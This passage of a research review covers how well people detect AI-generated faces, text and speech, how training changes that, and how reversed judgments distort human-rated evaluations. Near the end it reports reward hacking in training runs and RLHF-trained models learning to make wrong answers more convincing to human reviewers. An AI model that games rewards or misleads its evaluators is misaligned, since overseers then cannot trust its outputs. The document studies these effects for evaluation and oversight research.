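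Nobody can probe a person's judgment the way Laubrock probed a model. Zhao's method uses people's choices to infer how they used cues. Because each person made only one choice, the method's weights describe the group and can't show whether some people consistently reversed a cue while others used it correctly.

A task that never mentions AI can indirectly show what people register. Sulimani and colleagues showed 54 people a series of faces and later asked them to pick the one they had seen before from each of several pairs. People recognised 72.9% of the AI faces and 66.6% of the real ones, but the difference seems to reflect a tendency to choose AI faces rather than better memory for them. Accuracy was lower when both faces in a pair were AI (65.5%) than when both were real (74.8%). The advantage for AI faces appeared only in mixed pairs, where people chose the AI face about 61% of the time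 although it was the correct answer in only half of them.

People therefore seem to have felt they had seen the AI faces before, which fits the finding that StyleGAN2 faces look more familiar than real ones. They responded to a difference between AI and real faces without being asked to look for one. Their scores on the memory test barely correlated with how well they later labelled the same faces as AI or human (r = −0.08), although with only 54 people a modest correlation could have gone undetected.

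## Do experience and training undo the reversal?

If judges score below chance because they misread a difference they can perceive, learning what AI output is like should raise their scores above chance. A rise in d′ would be evidence of this learning, since growing suspicion alone would leave d′ unchanged. The source of the learning also matters, because feedback shows judges which of their answers were wrong, and people rarely get such feedback in daily life. Someone who mistakes a generated profile picture for a photograph usually never finds out.

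### Feedback on a reversed cue

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 254 Czech speakers, who each compared 17 pairs of short passages. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants said which passage was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how sure they were. Half were shown the right answer after every pair, and the rest saw their results only at the end.

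Accuracy was 55.4% without feedback and 65.1% with it, equivalent to d′ values of 0.19 and 0.55 on the yes/no scale. A bias towards answering "human" cannot explain the difference, because this was a forced choice between two items. The odds of a correct answer also rose by about 5% with each pair in the feedback group, but did not rise in the other group.

Participants' answers to the readability question show part of what they learned. They found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one. Someone who always labeled the easier passage as AI would have been right about 70% of the time, more often than either group.

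The published odds ratios allow a rough estimate of how feedback changed this habit. Without feedback, participants were right about 85% of the time when they found the human passage easier, but only about 43% of the time when they found the AI passage easier. With feedback, the figures were about 82% and 58%. Nearly all the improvement came from pairs where the cue had misled participants, as expected if feedback corrected a reversed cue. The correction was incomplete, since participants with feedback still did much better when they found the human passage easier.

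Feedback also changed the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Without it, each extra point on the seven-point confidence scale was associated with about 13% lower odds of being right, and the most confident answers were wrong more often than right. This pattern disappeared in the feedback group. Milička and colleagues also noticed several people who were consistently wrong, all in the group without feedback. This is weaker evidence, because each person judged only 17 pairs, so a few would score well below half by chance.

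### What experience teaches

The best human detectors on record had no training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60, half human and half AI, and to explain each verdict. Five experts who regularly used language models for writing or editing had individual accuracies of about 79% to 96%. Their majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles.

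Four people who did not use language models for writing read only the first batch. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human articles as AI, a d′ of about 0.1, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They relied on some reversed cues, such as expecting people to write more grammatically than machines, while the experts knew that human articles contain more errors. Jakesch's readers had made the same mistake with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

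The experts mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%) and originality (24%). They knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the non-experts suspected any fancy word.

The experts still recognised GPT-4o's articles after GPT-4o had paraphrased them sentence by sentence. On average, each expert caught 95% of the paraphrased articles and mislabelled 4% of the human articles as AI-generated. The experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, up from 70% before the paraphrasing. The paraphraser was itself a language model, so it may have added more of this vocabulary.

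These results do not show that using chatbots is enough, because Russell and colleagues selected their experts for performance. One expert came from a pilot group of five. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar experience, gave them five difficult articles, and kept the five who got at least four right. Four of those then classified at least 54 of 60 articles correctly. The other six recruits failed, although some able judges will also fail a test of five articles. The selection inflates the experts' scores only on the first batch, because the other 240 articles were new to them.

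Elsewhere, experience has helped unevenly:

- How often people used language models made no difference in Milička's experiment, with or without feedback. According to Ramos, using AI tools made no difference to Högemann's participants either, whereas knowing about AI music services did help Figueiredo's listeners.
- Familiarity with poetry did not help Porter and Machery's readers. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, review other mixed results. Art majors were no better than other students at recognising AI poetry, but people with more experience of haiku were better at recognising AI haiku.
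- In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish AI news articles from human ones as a group, but those who reported more expertise in the subject were more accurate (r = 0.35).

One way to reconcile these findings is that editing AI text gives people labelled examples. An editor who asks a chatbot for a draft knows where every sentence came from and has to correct its recurring faults. People scrolling through a mixture of human and AI posts don't learn which are which. One of Russell's non-experts used several chatbots every day, but not for writing.

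Unlabelled exposure may even make people more trusting. Among the 187 participants in Chein's experiment, heavier users of smartphones and social media mistook AI texts for human ones more often, but their d′ was not significantly lower. The intelligence analysts studied by Kamali and colleagues showed a similar pattern before training. Daily users of generative AI wrongly suspected 18.5% of real images, compared with 40.5% for those who rarely used it. Yet the daily users' overall accuracy was only four points higher (72% compared with 68%), so they must have missed more of the AI images. Each group had only about ten people.

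Some people seem to be reliably better than others. Ramos summarises an experiment by Chow and colleagues (2026) in which 250 adults judged faces with 61% accuracy and some individuals were consistently better. In Chein's study, people who did well on a test of abstract reasoning had a higher d′, but empathy made no difference. Consistency alone does not prove skill, though, since someone who misreads the same cue every time is also consistent.

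### Why advice about faults can raise only suspicion

Many training programmes teach people to look for faults such as merged fingers, impossible shadows or garbled lettering. But real photographs also contain blur, compression marks and awkward hands, so people who look for faults may answer "AI" more often without getting better at telling real pictures from generated ones.

For example, a judge with reversed cues, a d′ of −0.5 and a criterion of 0.3 labels 29% of AI items and 48% of human items as AI. If advice lowers the criterion to −0.3 and changes nothing else, the judge catches 52% of the AI items, which would look like a large improvement in a study that reported only hit rates. But the false-alarm rate also rises, to 71%, and balanced accuracy stays at 41%.

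Telling the two effects apart therefore requires either both rates or a forced-choice test.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans, who then judged ten AI images and five real ones. The table gives d′ and c calculated from the average rates.

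| Lesson | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written tips about faults | 69% | 17% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| The same tips with example images | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Game of finding the fault | 66% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| Ten images with feedback, no tips | 60% | 16% | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| Explanation of how generators work | 64% | 16% | 1.37 | 0.31 |

The illustrated tips produced the largest gain, raising the hit rate by 13 percentage points, but mostly because people became more willing to call any image AI-generated. If d′ had stayed at 1.28, the lower criterion alone would have raised the hit rate to about 71%, which accounts for roughly 10 of the 13 points. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their tests of this were inconclusive. With the illustrated tips, accuracy on real images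 could have fallen by up to 9 points. Two weeks later, none of the trained groups detected AI images significantly better than the untrained group.

Ten images with feedback did not help, although feedback did help in the Czech experiment. People who had no lesson were already well above chance with these images, so there was no overall reversal for feedback to correct. The Czech readers also saw more examples, in matched pairs that made the differences easier to notice.

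Other attempts to teach people to spot faults have had mixed results. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) tested three kinds of training for detecting AI faces against no training. According to Kamali and colleagues, written checklists without examples or feedback produced no significant improvement. They also describe a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which training improved accuracy on GAN faces by nearly 20 points but reduced it on real faces by 5. Both H and F rose, so growing suspicion probably contributed to the gain on GAN faces, although H rose much more.

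Nightingale and Farid combined a lesson about faults in AI-generated faces with feedback after every face. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, their 219 new participants were right 59.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the untrained group. If participants gave both answers about equally often, d′ rose from about −0.1 to 0.46. Because there were equal numbers of real and AI faces, participants could not have reached 59.0% just by calling more faces AI-generated. But the overall figure does not show what happened to the reversal for White faces, or how much the lesson and the feedback each contributed.

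#### Training intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues gave their 32 analysts a 30-minute lesson with 50 AI images and 7 real ones. The real images contained ordinary photographic flaws, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and the criterion fell by 0.12, but not reliably (p = 0.23). The lesson therefore seems to have improved the analysts' detection rather than just made them more suspicious. However, every analyst received the lesson, so practice could explain some of the gain.

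The study's headline results are less reliable. It reports a gain of 9 points overall and emphasises that the improvement came from real images, where the gain was 14 points. Half the analysts judged image set A before the lesson and set B afterwards, and the other half did the reverse. The published estimates compare how much the two groups improved. Since both groups had the lesson, its effect cancels out, and the comparison shows which image set was easier.

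Comparing each set before and after the lesson gives a better estimate. Accuracy rose from 72% to 78% on set A and from 68% to 73% on set B. The gain was about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones, for an average of between 5 and 6 points. The changes in d′ and c do not have this problem, because the researchers calculated them from the rates before and after training.

#### Warning people in advance

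Ramos describes a small experiment by Kober and colleagues (2026) in which women chatted with an AI and with a human experimenter. Those who knew beforehand that a partner might be a chatbot identified their partners correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. If human and AI partners were equally common, guessing "AI" more often could not by itself explain that difference. The warning probably led people to look for evidence during the conversation, whereas participants in the group-chat study had to recall it afterwards. Because the unwarned group performed at chance, not below it, the experiment does not show that a warning can correct a reversed cue.

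### Teaching the direction of a cue

*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method, based on Miller's findings, that directly addresses the reversed cues. The training drew people's attention to the whole face's distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness, rather than to visible faults. It did not tell people how to use these qualities.

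All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled, from about 40% to 80% according to the BBC News Brasil report *Can you identify an AI-generated face?* (2026). Dawel and colleagues also found that participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after training. A control study ruled out practice as the explanation, and an online version produced similar gains.

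To improve from 40% to 80% accuracy, participants must have started using information they had previously neglected. Reversing all their answers would have raised their accuracy only to 60%, and growing suspicion cannot explain the improvement if the test had equal numbers of AI and human faces.

Dawel explains in the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that untrained people often take symmetry, good proportions and attractiveness as signs of a real person. Miller's cue analysis supports this for proportions but not for symmetry or attractiveness.

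Training corrected reversed judgments most clearly when it made people compare AI and human items on the qualities they had misread. Milička's readers compared texts on readability, and Dawel's participants compared faces on their overall look. Lessons about faults can add a helpful cue, which raises d′, but they give people no reason to stop trusting a well-proportioned face that has no visible fault. This may be why Gray's short lesson brought ordinary participants up to chance but not above it. When such a lesson only lists things to be suspicious of, much of its effect can be a change in the criterion.

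### When cues go stale

Even a correctly learned cue works only as long as AI output keeps the feature. Dawel's participants trained on faces from the StyleGAN family, and she has said the next step is to test whether the training works for other AI faces. At least one of the six qualities may not carry over. StyleGAN2's faces had looked less distinctive than real ones, but Ivory and colleagues' participants rated Adobe Firefly's faces as slightly more distinctive than real ones (3.18 compared with 3.05 out of 5). With Firefly's faces, a judge who had learned to suspect bland faces would therefore be using a cue that points slightly the wrong way.

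Russell's experiment comes closest to testing experienced judges on a new generation of models. OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model while the study was under way, and none of the experts had seen text from such a model before. Four of the five still caught at least 90% of the articles by o1-Pro. The researchers then collected the experts' lists of clues and told o1-Pro to avoid them. The same four caught at least 87% of these articles, though one also mislabeled 23% of the human articles as AI-generated.

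Different experts relied on different clues, so AI text that avoided some of these clues did not fool everyone. An expert who depended heavily on one type of clue was easier to fool. One expert, who focused on typical ChatGPT vocabulary, had caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles and mistaken no human-written articles for AI. With articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model this expert had never used, the hit rate fell to 80% and the false-alarm rate rose to 30%.

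The fifth expert treated contractions and slang as signs of human writing. This expert caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, which wrote more informally, and none of those written to avoid the experts' clues. The expert mistook only 0% to 3% of human articles for AI, so the cue had mostly become useless rather than reversed. Russell and colleagues gave no feedback, and the expert kept calling almost every article human.

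## What reversed judgments do to evaluations based on human ratings

Developers who test an AI system rarely have judges as good as Russell's experts and usually recruit ordinary people online. In tests of human-likeness, judges say which items came from a person, and the system's score is the share of its items they attribute to a person. Speech researchers ask listeners how natural a voice sounds. Public leaderboards such as LMArena show visitors the outputs of two models and ask which they prefer. Developers also train *reward models* to predict such preferences, then use the predictions to rank generators or train them further.

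Researchers doubted these ratings before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from human ones better than chance, and that short training sessions raised accuracy only to about 55%. Guessing adds noise to an evaluation, but judges who reverse the labels do more damage because they consistently give the higher score to the less human item.

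### Why 73% is no better an imitation than 27%

If judges pick a system as the human in a share x of forced choices, they are right in the remaining 1 − x, and reversing all their answers would make them right in x. The distance between the system and real people is therefore

|d′| = √2 · |z(x)|

which is 0.87 both for the 73% that GPT-4.5 reached with a persona and for a score of 27%. A perfect imitation scores 50%, because it leaves judges nothing to go on.

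Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their paper, call a score above 50% a much stronger test of a model's ability than a score that merely isn't below it. This is statistically reasonable, because interrogators who guess at random will produce a score near 50%, not 73%. A high score also matters to anyone worried about deception, because a swindler benefits from a chatbot that seems more human than a person. But if the score is meant to measure how closely a model resembles a person, 73% is a worse result than 50%.

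Image researchers have used a similar scale. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard test in which 30 paid judges each classify 50 real and 50 generated images. The score is the judges' error rate. The paper interprets a score of 50% as meaning that the generated images are indistinguishable from real ones, calls anything higher "hyper-realism", and treats higher scores as better.

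The best generator in their face experiments, StyleGAN, scored 50.7% with portraits 64 pixels wide. Judges took 62.2% of its faces for real and 39.3% of the real portraits for fakes. H was therefore 37.8% and F was 39.3%, which gives a d′ of −0.04 and a c of 0.29, so the 62.2% reflects a lean towards answering "real" rather than a reversal. With portraits 1,024 pixels wide, from a different collection, StyleGAN scored only 27.6%. Zhou and colleagues point out that some collections of photographs look less real than others, for example because of low resolution, so a generator can gain points when judges mistake poor real photographs for fakes.

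### Synthetic items that outscore real ones

Listeners sometimes rate synthetic speech above recordings of people, although detection tests have not shown a clear reversal for voices. In the usual test, listeners rate a clip's naturalness from 1 to 5, and researchers report the average, called the *mean opinion score*. In a comparative version, listeners say how much better or worse one clip is than another. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) examined 20 speech systems released between 2022 and 2024. Developers had reported scores above those of real speech for four of the systems and on par with it for three more.

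Listeners can give a voice a high score of this kind without taking it for a person. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) ran two tests on seven systems, with recordings of professional voice actors for comparison. In one test, listeners rated quality from 0 to 100. In the other, they heard one clip at a time and said whether it came from a human or a machine. They called 29% of the actors' recordings machine-generated, and that rate is F throughout the table.

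| Voice | Quality rating | H | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | 85.4 | 29% | −0.02 |
| ElevenLabs | 80.4 | 30% | 0.02 |
| XTTS | 76.6 | 58% | 0.75 |
| Human recordings | 74.8 | | |
| StyleTTS2 | 71.2 | 61% | 0.83 |
| F5-TTS | 70.8 | 50% | 0.54 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 68.2 | 55% | 0.68 |
| VoiceCraft | 49.0 | 69% | 1.05 |

XTTS scored higher than the voice actors on quality, but listeners called it a machine twice as often. PlayHT scored more than ten points higher than the actors on quality, and listeners called it human about as often as them. With a different set of recordings, listeners called StyleTTS2 human 61% of the time and the real speaker 78% of the time, although StyleTTS2's developers had reported that listeners preferred it to those recordings.

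Varadhan and colleagues suspect that people who rate quality pay attention to how closely a clip matches the reference recording and overlook a slightly digital sound. The instructions for the detection test probably contributed too. The researchers told listeners to listen for robotic voice quality, odd pauses and similar faults, which would have raised H for any system that had them.

Quality ratings also change from one test to the next. XTTS narrowly beat human speech in Varadhan's test, but the 200 listeners recruited by Minixhofer and colleagues gave it 2.77 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.70 for real speech. The best of the 20 systems in that test got 3.41. For *MultiVox* (2025), ten expert raters scored spoken questions that depended on emotion or other vocal cues. They gave professional voice actors 4.5 for naturalness and two speech systems 3.3 and 2.1. *Good practices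 for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) advises reviewers that a mean opinion score obtained in isolation is not meaningful and cannot be compared with scores from other papers.

There is some evidence of why synthetic faces beat real ones in human ratings. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces by either image fidelity or aesthetic preference. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were photographs of celebrities. Afterwards, the participants rated how attractive each face was. Between the two photographs in each set, participants tended to rank the more attractive person higher. This tendency was weaker but still present when they ranked by fidelity.

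Mannering and colleagues used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard with *Elo ratings*, a chess system in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. They matched the less attractive photograph in each set against the more attractive AI face. The AI faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of the comparisons. In the opposite pairing, the photographs led by only 12 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because the average gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first pairing and 10 in the second. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

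In Miller's detection experiment, by contrast, judges correctly took attractiveness as a sign that a face was AI-generated. A feature that helps a face win a quality comparison can therefore lead judges to identify it as AI-generated in a detection test, so evaluators cannot substitute one kind of score for the other.

### When a larger crowd does worse

Evaluators often try to correct for unreliable judges by recruiting more of them and taking a majority vote. If n judges (an odd number) answer independently and each is right with probability p, then

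P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. This probability rises with n if p is above one half and falls if p is below it. Porter and Machery's poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time. With that p, a majority of 11 judges is right 41% of the time, a majority of 101 about 25%, and a majority of 1,001 less than 2%.

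The formula is too pessimistic for real poems because it assumes that every poem has the same p. Suppose 60% of people judge one poem correctly and 40% judge another correctly. A large crowd will nearly always be right about the first and wrong about the second. As a crowd grows, its accuracy approaches the share of poems that more than half of people judge correctly. If the percentages for individual poems follow a bell curve around 46.6% with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 41% of the poems are above 50%, so a large crowd's accuracy would be near 41%, slightly worse than a single reader's.

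The average accuracy of individual judges doesn't show whether a large crowd's majority vote will be mostly right or mostly wrong. If 60% of people get each of 60 items right on a 100-item test, and 20% get each of the other 40 right, individuals average 44% but the majority vote scores 60%. If instead 90% get each of 40 items right and 45% get each of the other 60 right, individuals average 63% but the majority vote scores only 40%.

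A large crowd would judge the White StyleGAN2 faces less accurately than an individual would. Miller's participants correctly identified 34% of the AI faces and 51% of the photographs. With the same spread of 15 points, a large crowd would correctly identify only about 14% of the AI faces and about 53% of the photographs. Its balanced accuracy would be about 34%, compared with 43% for an individual.

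Experiments on pooling judgments of faces have had mixed results. Kramer and Cartledge (2024), in *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, found that larger crowds did better, but averaging two answers from the same person helped little. In their second experiment, participants also estimated how many others would agree with them. The researchers used these estimates to find the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one more people gave than participants had predicted. If 40% of people call a face synthetic when participants expected only 25% to do so, the method's answer is "synthetic", even though most people disagreed. Majority voting worked best for small crowds and the surprisingly popular answer for larger ones. That would make sense if some faces fool most people but not a minority who know that they are in the minority.

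The super-recogniser study gives less reason for optimism about ordinary judges. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, reports that combining the answers of eight super-recognisers significantly improved their accuracy, but combining those of the controls, who were right 50.7% of the time, did not help. Dunn and colleagues also found that super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI if it was close to average, and that controls were not. Pooling can strengthen a correct cue that judges share, but the controls did not use averageness as a cue. The two studies may disagree about ordinary people because they used different faces. A majority vote helps only where most people are right about most of the faces.

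### Flipping the answers

If judges reliably have the labels reversed, an evaluator could reverse their answers. Hegeman and Trueblood (2024), in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, tested a more careful version of this idea on Miller's data and on new judgments from 147 people. They set aside 32 faces whose origin they knew and used each judge's ratings of those faces to fit a curve:

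P(AI) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx))

x is the judge's rating of how likely a face is to be AI, α corrects for the judge's bias toward one answer, and β gives the direction and strength of the evidence in the judge's ratings. β is negative for a judge who reverses the labels, so the curve turns a high rating into a low probability that the face is AI. If the judge is guessing, β is near zero and the ratings barely affect the probability.

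Simply averaging the judges' ratings failed on these faces. Giving more weight to accurate judges helped somewhat, and averaging the recalibrated ratings worked well. However, 32 faces are too few to establish whether any one judge is slightly better or worse than chance. A judge with a long-run accuracy of 40% will get more than half of 32 faces right about 9% of the time, and a judge with an accuracy of 46.6% will do so about 29% of the time.

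Reversing everyone's judgments is riskier. In the forced-choice test by Gray and colleagues, it would have raised the accuracy of the untrained Prolific group from 42% to 58%. For Prolific participants given five minutes of training, accuracy would have risen only from 48% to 52%, and for trained super-recognisers it would have fallen from 64% to 36%. With the Firefly faces used by Ivory and colleagues, it would have fallen from 65.5% to 34.5%. The wording of the question can also matter, as it did when Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge. Before reversing any judgments, an evaluator therefore needs to check them against known answers for the same kind of judge, item and task.

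#### The mirror-image solution

Evaluators who have no known answers sometimes estimate how reliable each judge is from the pattern of agreement among judges. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It treats the true origin of each item as unknown, and gives each judge j a hit rate Hⱼ and a false-alarm rate Fⱼ. The probability of the answers that a group of judges gives to one item is then

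p · Π hⱼ + (1 − p) · Π fⱼ

where p is the share of AI items and Π means multiplying over all the judges. For a judge who answered "AI", hⱼ is Hⱼ and fⱼ is Fⱼ. For a judge who answered "human", they are 1 − Hⱼ and 1 − Fⱼ. The computation starts from provisional labels, often the majority vote. It estimates every judge's rates from those labels, uses the rates to revise the labels, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

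Exchanging H and F for every judge and replacing p with 1 − p swaps the two halves of the formula and leaves their sum unchanged, so the answers fit two opposite accounts equally well. In one account, H is 30.5%, F is 47.8%, and the judges are worse than chance, while in the other, every label is reversed, the two rates are swapped, and the same judges are better than chance. Collecting more answers cannot settle which account is true, because every new answer fits both.

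Users of the method choose between the two mirror-image accounts by assuming that judges mostly beat chance, either explicitly or by starting from the majority vote. When most judges have the labels reversed, this assumption leads users to the wrong account, which gives the most weight to the most thoroughly reversed judges. Users can prevent the error by including some items of known origin, or by knowing what share of the items are AI. For example, if they know the share is only 20%, they can reject the wrong account because it would put the share at 80%. Knowing the share doesn't help when the test is balanced, because both accounts then put it at 50%.

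The basic method also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently once an item's origin is fixed. But judges who share a reversed cue tend to misjudge the same items, so the method may instead separate ordinary-looking faces from odd-looking ones, a division that only partly matches the one between AI and human faces.

### Training on what raters reward

Biased ratings do more harm when developers train on them, because training makes a generator produce more of whatever scores well. The most direct evidence is for attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits, edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, and scored the results with five reward models trained on human preferences. In four of the models, "attractive" was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. The correlation was only 0.30 in the fifth, ImageReward, whose developers had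 put the least emphasis on personal taste when instructing their raters. Attractiveness was not among the strongest correlates in two comparison models trained without preference data.

In one example, four reward models scored an attractive face from the 2022 generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 higher than an unattractive face from the 2026 generator GPT-Image-2, even though the older image had visible flaws. The bias also appeared in generated images. Generation guided by human preferences made faces younger and more feminine, and sometimes produced attractive faces when the prompt explicitly requested unattractive ones.

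*Position* (2025) found a related problem with photographs in general. The reward model HPSv3 scored clean generated images an average of 5.90 points higher than deliberately unpolished photographs from professional photography sites, even when the prompt asked for the unpolished look.

Developers can also reward human-likeness itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write messages like those of particular chatbot users and Reddit commenters. A language model compared each generated message with the real one and gave a score s from 1 (the real message seems more likely to be the user's) to 7 (the generated one does). The reward was

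r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so scores above 5 earned nothing extra. Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a message that seems much more human than a real one suggests *reward hacking*, where a model learns to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. They had seen this happen in early runs. But the reward still rises between 4, the midpoint, and 5, so the training continues to favour messages that seem slightly more human than the real ones.

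Judges mistook the trained model's chat messages for the real user's in 57% of pairs, a d′ of about −0.25. Two versions trained differently scored 49% and 50%. Wang and colleagues treat 57% as the best result, but a perfect imitation would score 50%. On Reddit, the same training raised the score from 41% to 50%, which is an improvement whether the goal is a higher score or one closer to 50%.

*Echo-N1* (2025) used a simpler reward, which the model being trained earned whenever a language model judge rated its sentence more likely to be human-written than machine-generated. This led to severe reward hacking, and the developers decided to train their own judge.

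Language models gave the verdicts in both of these experiments, so it is an inference, though a plausible one, that training on *people's* verdicts would create or deepen a reversal. Jakesch's readers fell below chance when the researchers merely selected profiles that people were likely to take for human, and training can change a generator's output in that direction much more than selection can. If judges take good proportions as a sign of a real face, a generator trained on their verdicts should produce increasingly well-proportioned faces, and its score would rise as those faces became less like real ones. Judges might eventually become suspicious of such faces, but a reward model fitted to their earlier verdicts would stay the same.

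### When liking is the right thing to measure

Preference ratings remain valid when developers want to know what people like. A listener choosing a voice for an audiobook doesn't need to mistake it for a person, and PlayHT's quality rating may be a good reason to choose it. The readers who preferred ChatGPT's poems were not mistaken about their own enjoyment. Judges can reverse the labels only when they are asked about an item's origin, because that question has a correct answer. Varadhan and colleagues designed their detection test to expose the limits of preference scores, but they think speech researchers should keep using those scores to guide development.

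The raters still have to resemble the eventual users, and the question has to match the intended use. Mannering's participants let attractiveness influence their answers even when the researchers asked about fidelity, so their rankings are better evidence of taste than of image quality. Evaluators must also decide whether to tell raters who or what made each item. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's listeners changed their preferences when the labels changed, so a blind rating may not predict what people will choose when they know a piece is AI-generated.

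### Testing human-likeness

Gray's experiments are a good model for a test of human-likeness. They used equal numbers of AI and human items, reported d′ and c separately, and checked the yes/no results with a forced choice. A fuller protocol would add several things:

- **Expectations.** Zhou and colleagues told their judges that half the images were fake, so that everyone started with the same expectation. This should reduce differences in c.
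- **Screening.** They also admitted only people who had correctly classified at least 65% of both real and fake images in a qualifying test. That keeps out careless judges, but also attentive ones who have the labels reversed, so the results no longer describe ordinary people. Obviously distorted items, like those Kramer used, can catch carelessness without excluding reversed judges.
- **Confidence ratings.** These allow analysts to check whether human items simply vary more than AI items, and whether confident answers are wrong more often.
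- **Separate results by item type.** An overall score can hide a reversal that affects only some items, such as White faces.
- **Many items.** If the share of judges answering "AI" varies between items of the same origin with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test needs about 63 AI items and 63 human ones for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between H and F. For a 5-point gap, it needs about 250 of each. These numbers apply even with unlimited judges.

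Evaluators should report the signed difference between judges' accuracy and chance as the main result, with zero as the target for an imitation. They also need new known-answer items whenever they test a new generator.

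## What failures of detection show about human oversight of AI

In tests of human-likeness, judges decide whether a person or an AI made something. People who oversee AI systems usually know that already, and have to decide whether an answer is correct, the system is honest, or its plan is safe. Experiments on faces and poems are relevant to these decisions only if people get both kinds of judgment wrong for similar reasons.

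The measures used for detecting AI-generated content also work for judging whether an AI's answers are correct. Here, H is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct answers they reject. A negative d′ means the reviewer rejects correct answers more often than wrong ones, and a positive c means they lean towards approval. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to overseers in this way in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, covering unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

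### Surface cues to correctness

A reviewer who can't check every claim has to rely on signs of competent work, such as fluent prose, a confident tone and plenty of detail. These signs had some value with human writers, who usually needed knowledge to produce them. A language model can produce them whether or not its answer is right, so they are useless for judging its work. If its wrong answers show more of these signs than its right ones, a reviewer who relies on them will do worse than chance.

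In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone by giving five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. They asked crowdworkers to mark answers that contained factual errors, and checked a subset themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with errors, according to the researchers | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers |
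|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Be assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% |

Assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked fewer errors in them. Even if every mark was justified, they caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with up to 57% in cautious ones. The table doesn't show how often they marked correct answers, so d′ can't be calculated from it. It is also unclear whether assertiveness was a reversed cue, because the researchers' percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

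Length and detail can also mislead human judges. Steyvers and colleagues (2024) report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible, and missed factual errors.

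However, in *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice, wording had little influence because participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it hedged. They often recognised inaccurate advice, but not always.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, or that a reward model predicts they would. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

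Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how well evaluators told wrong outputs from correct ones. F is an estimate that assumes half the outputs were correct.

| Task and reward | Stage | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | Before | 59% | 45% | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| | After | 35% | 52% | −0.44 | 0.17 |
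| Questions, general reward | Before | 53% | 35% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
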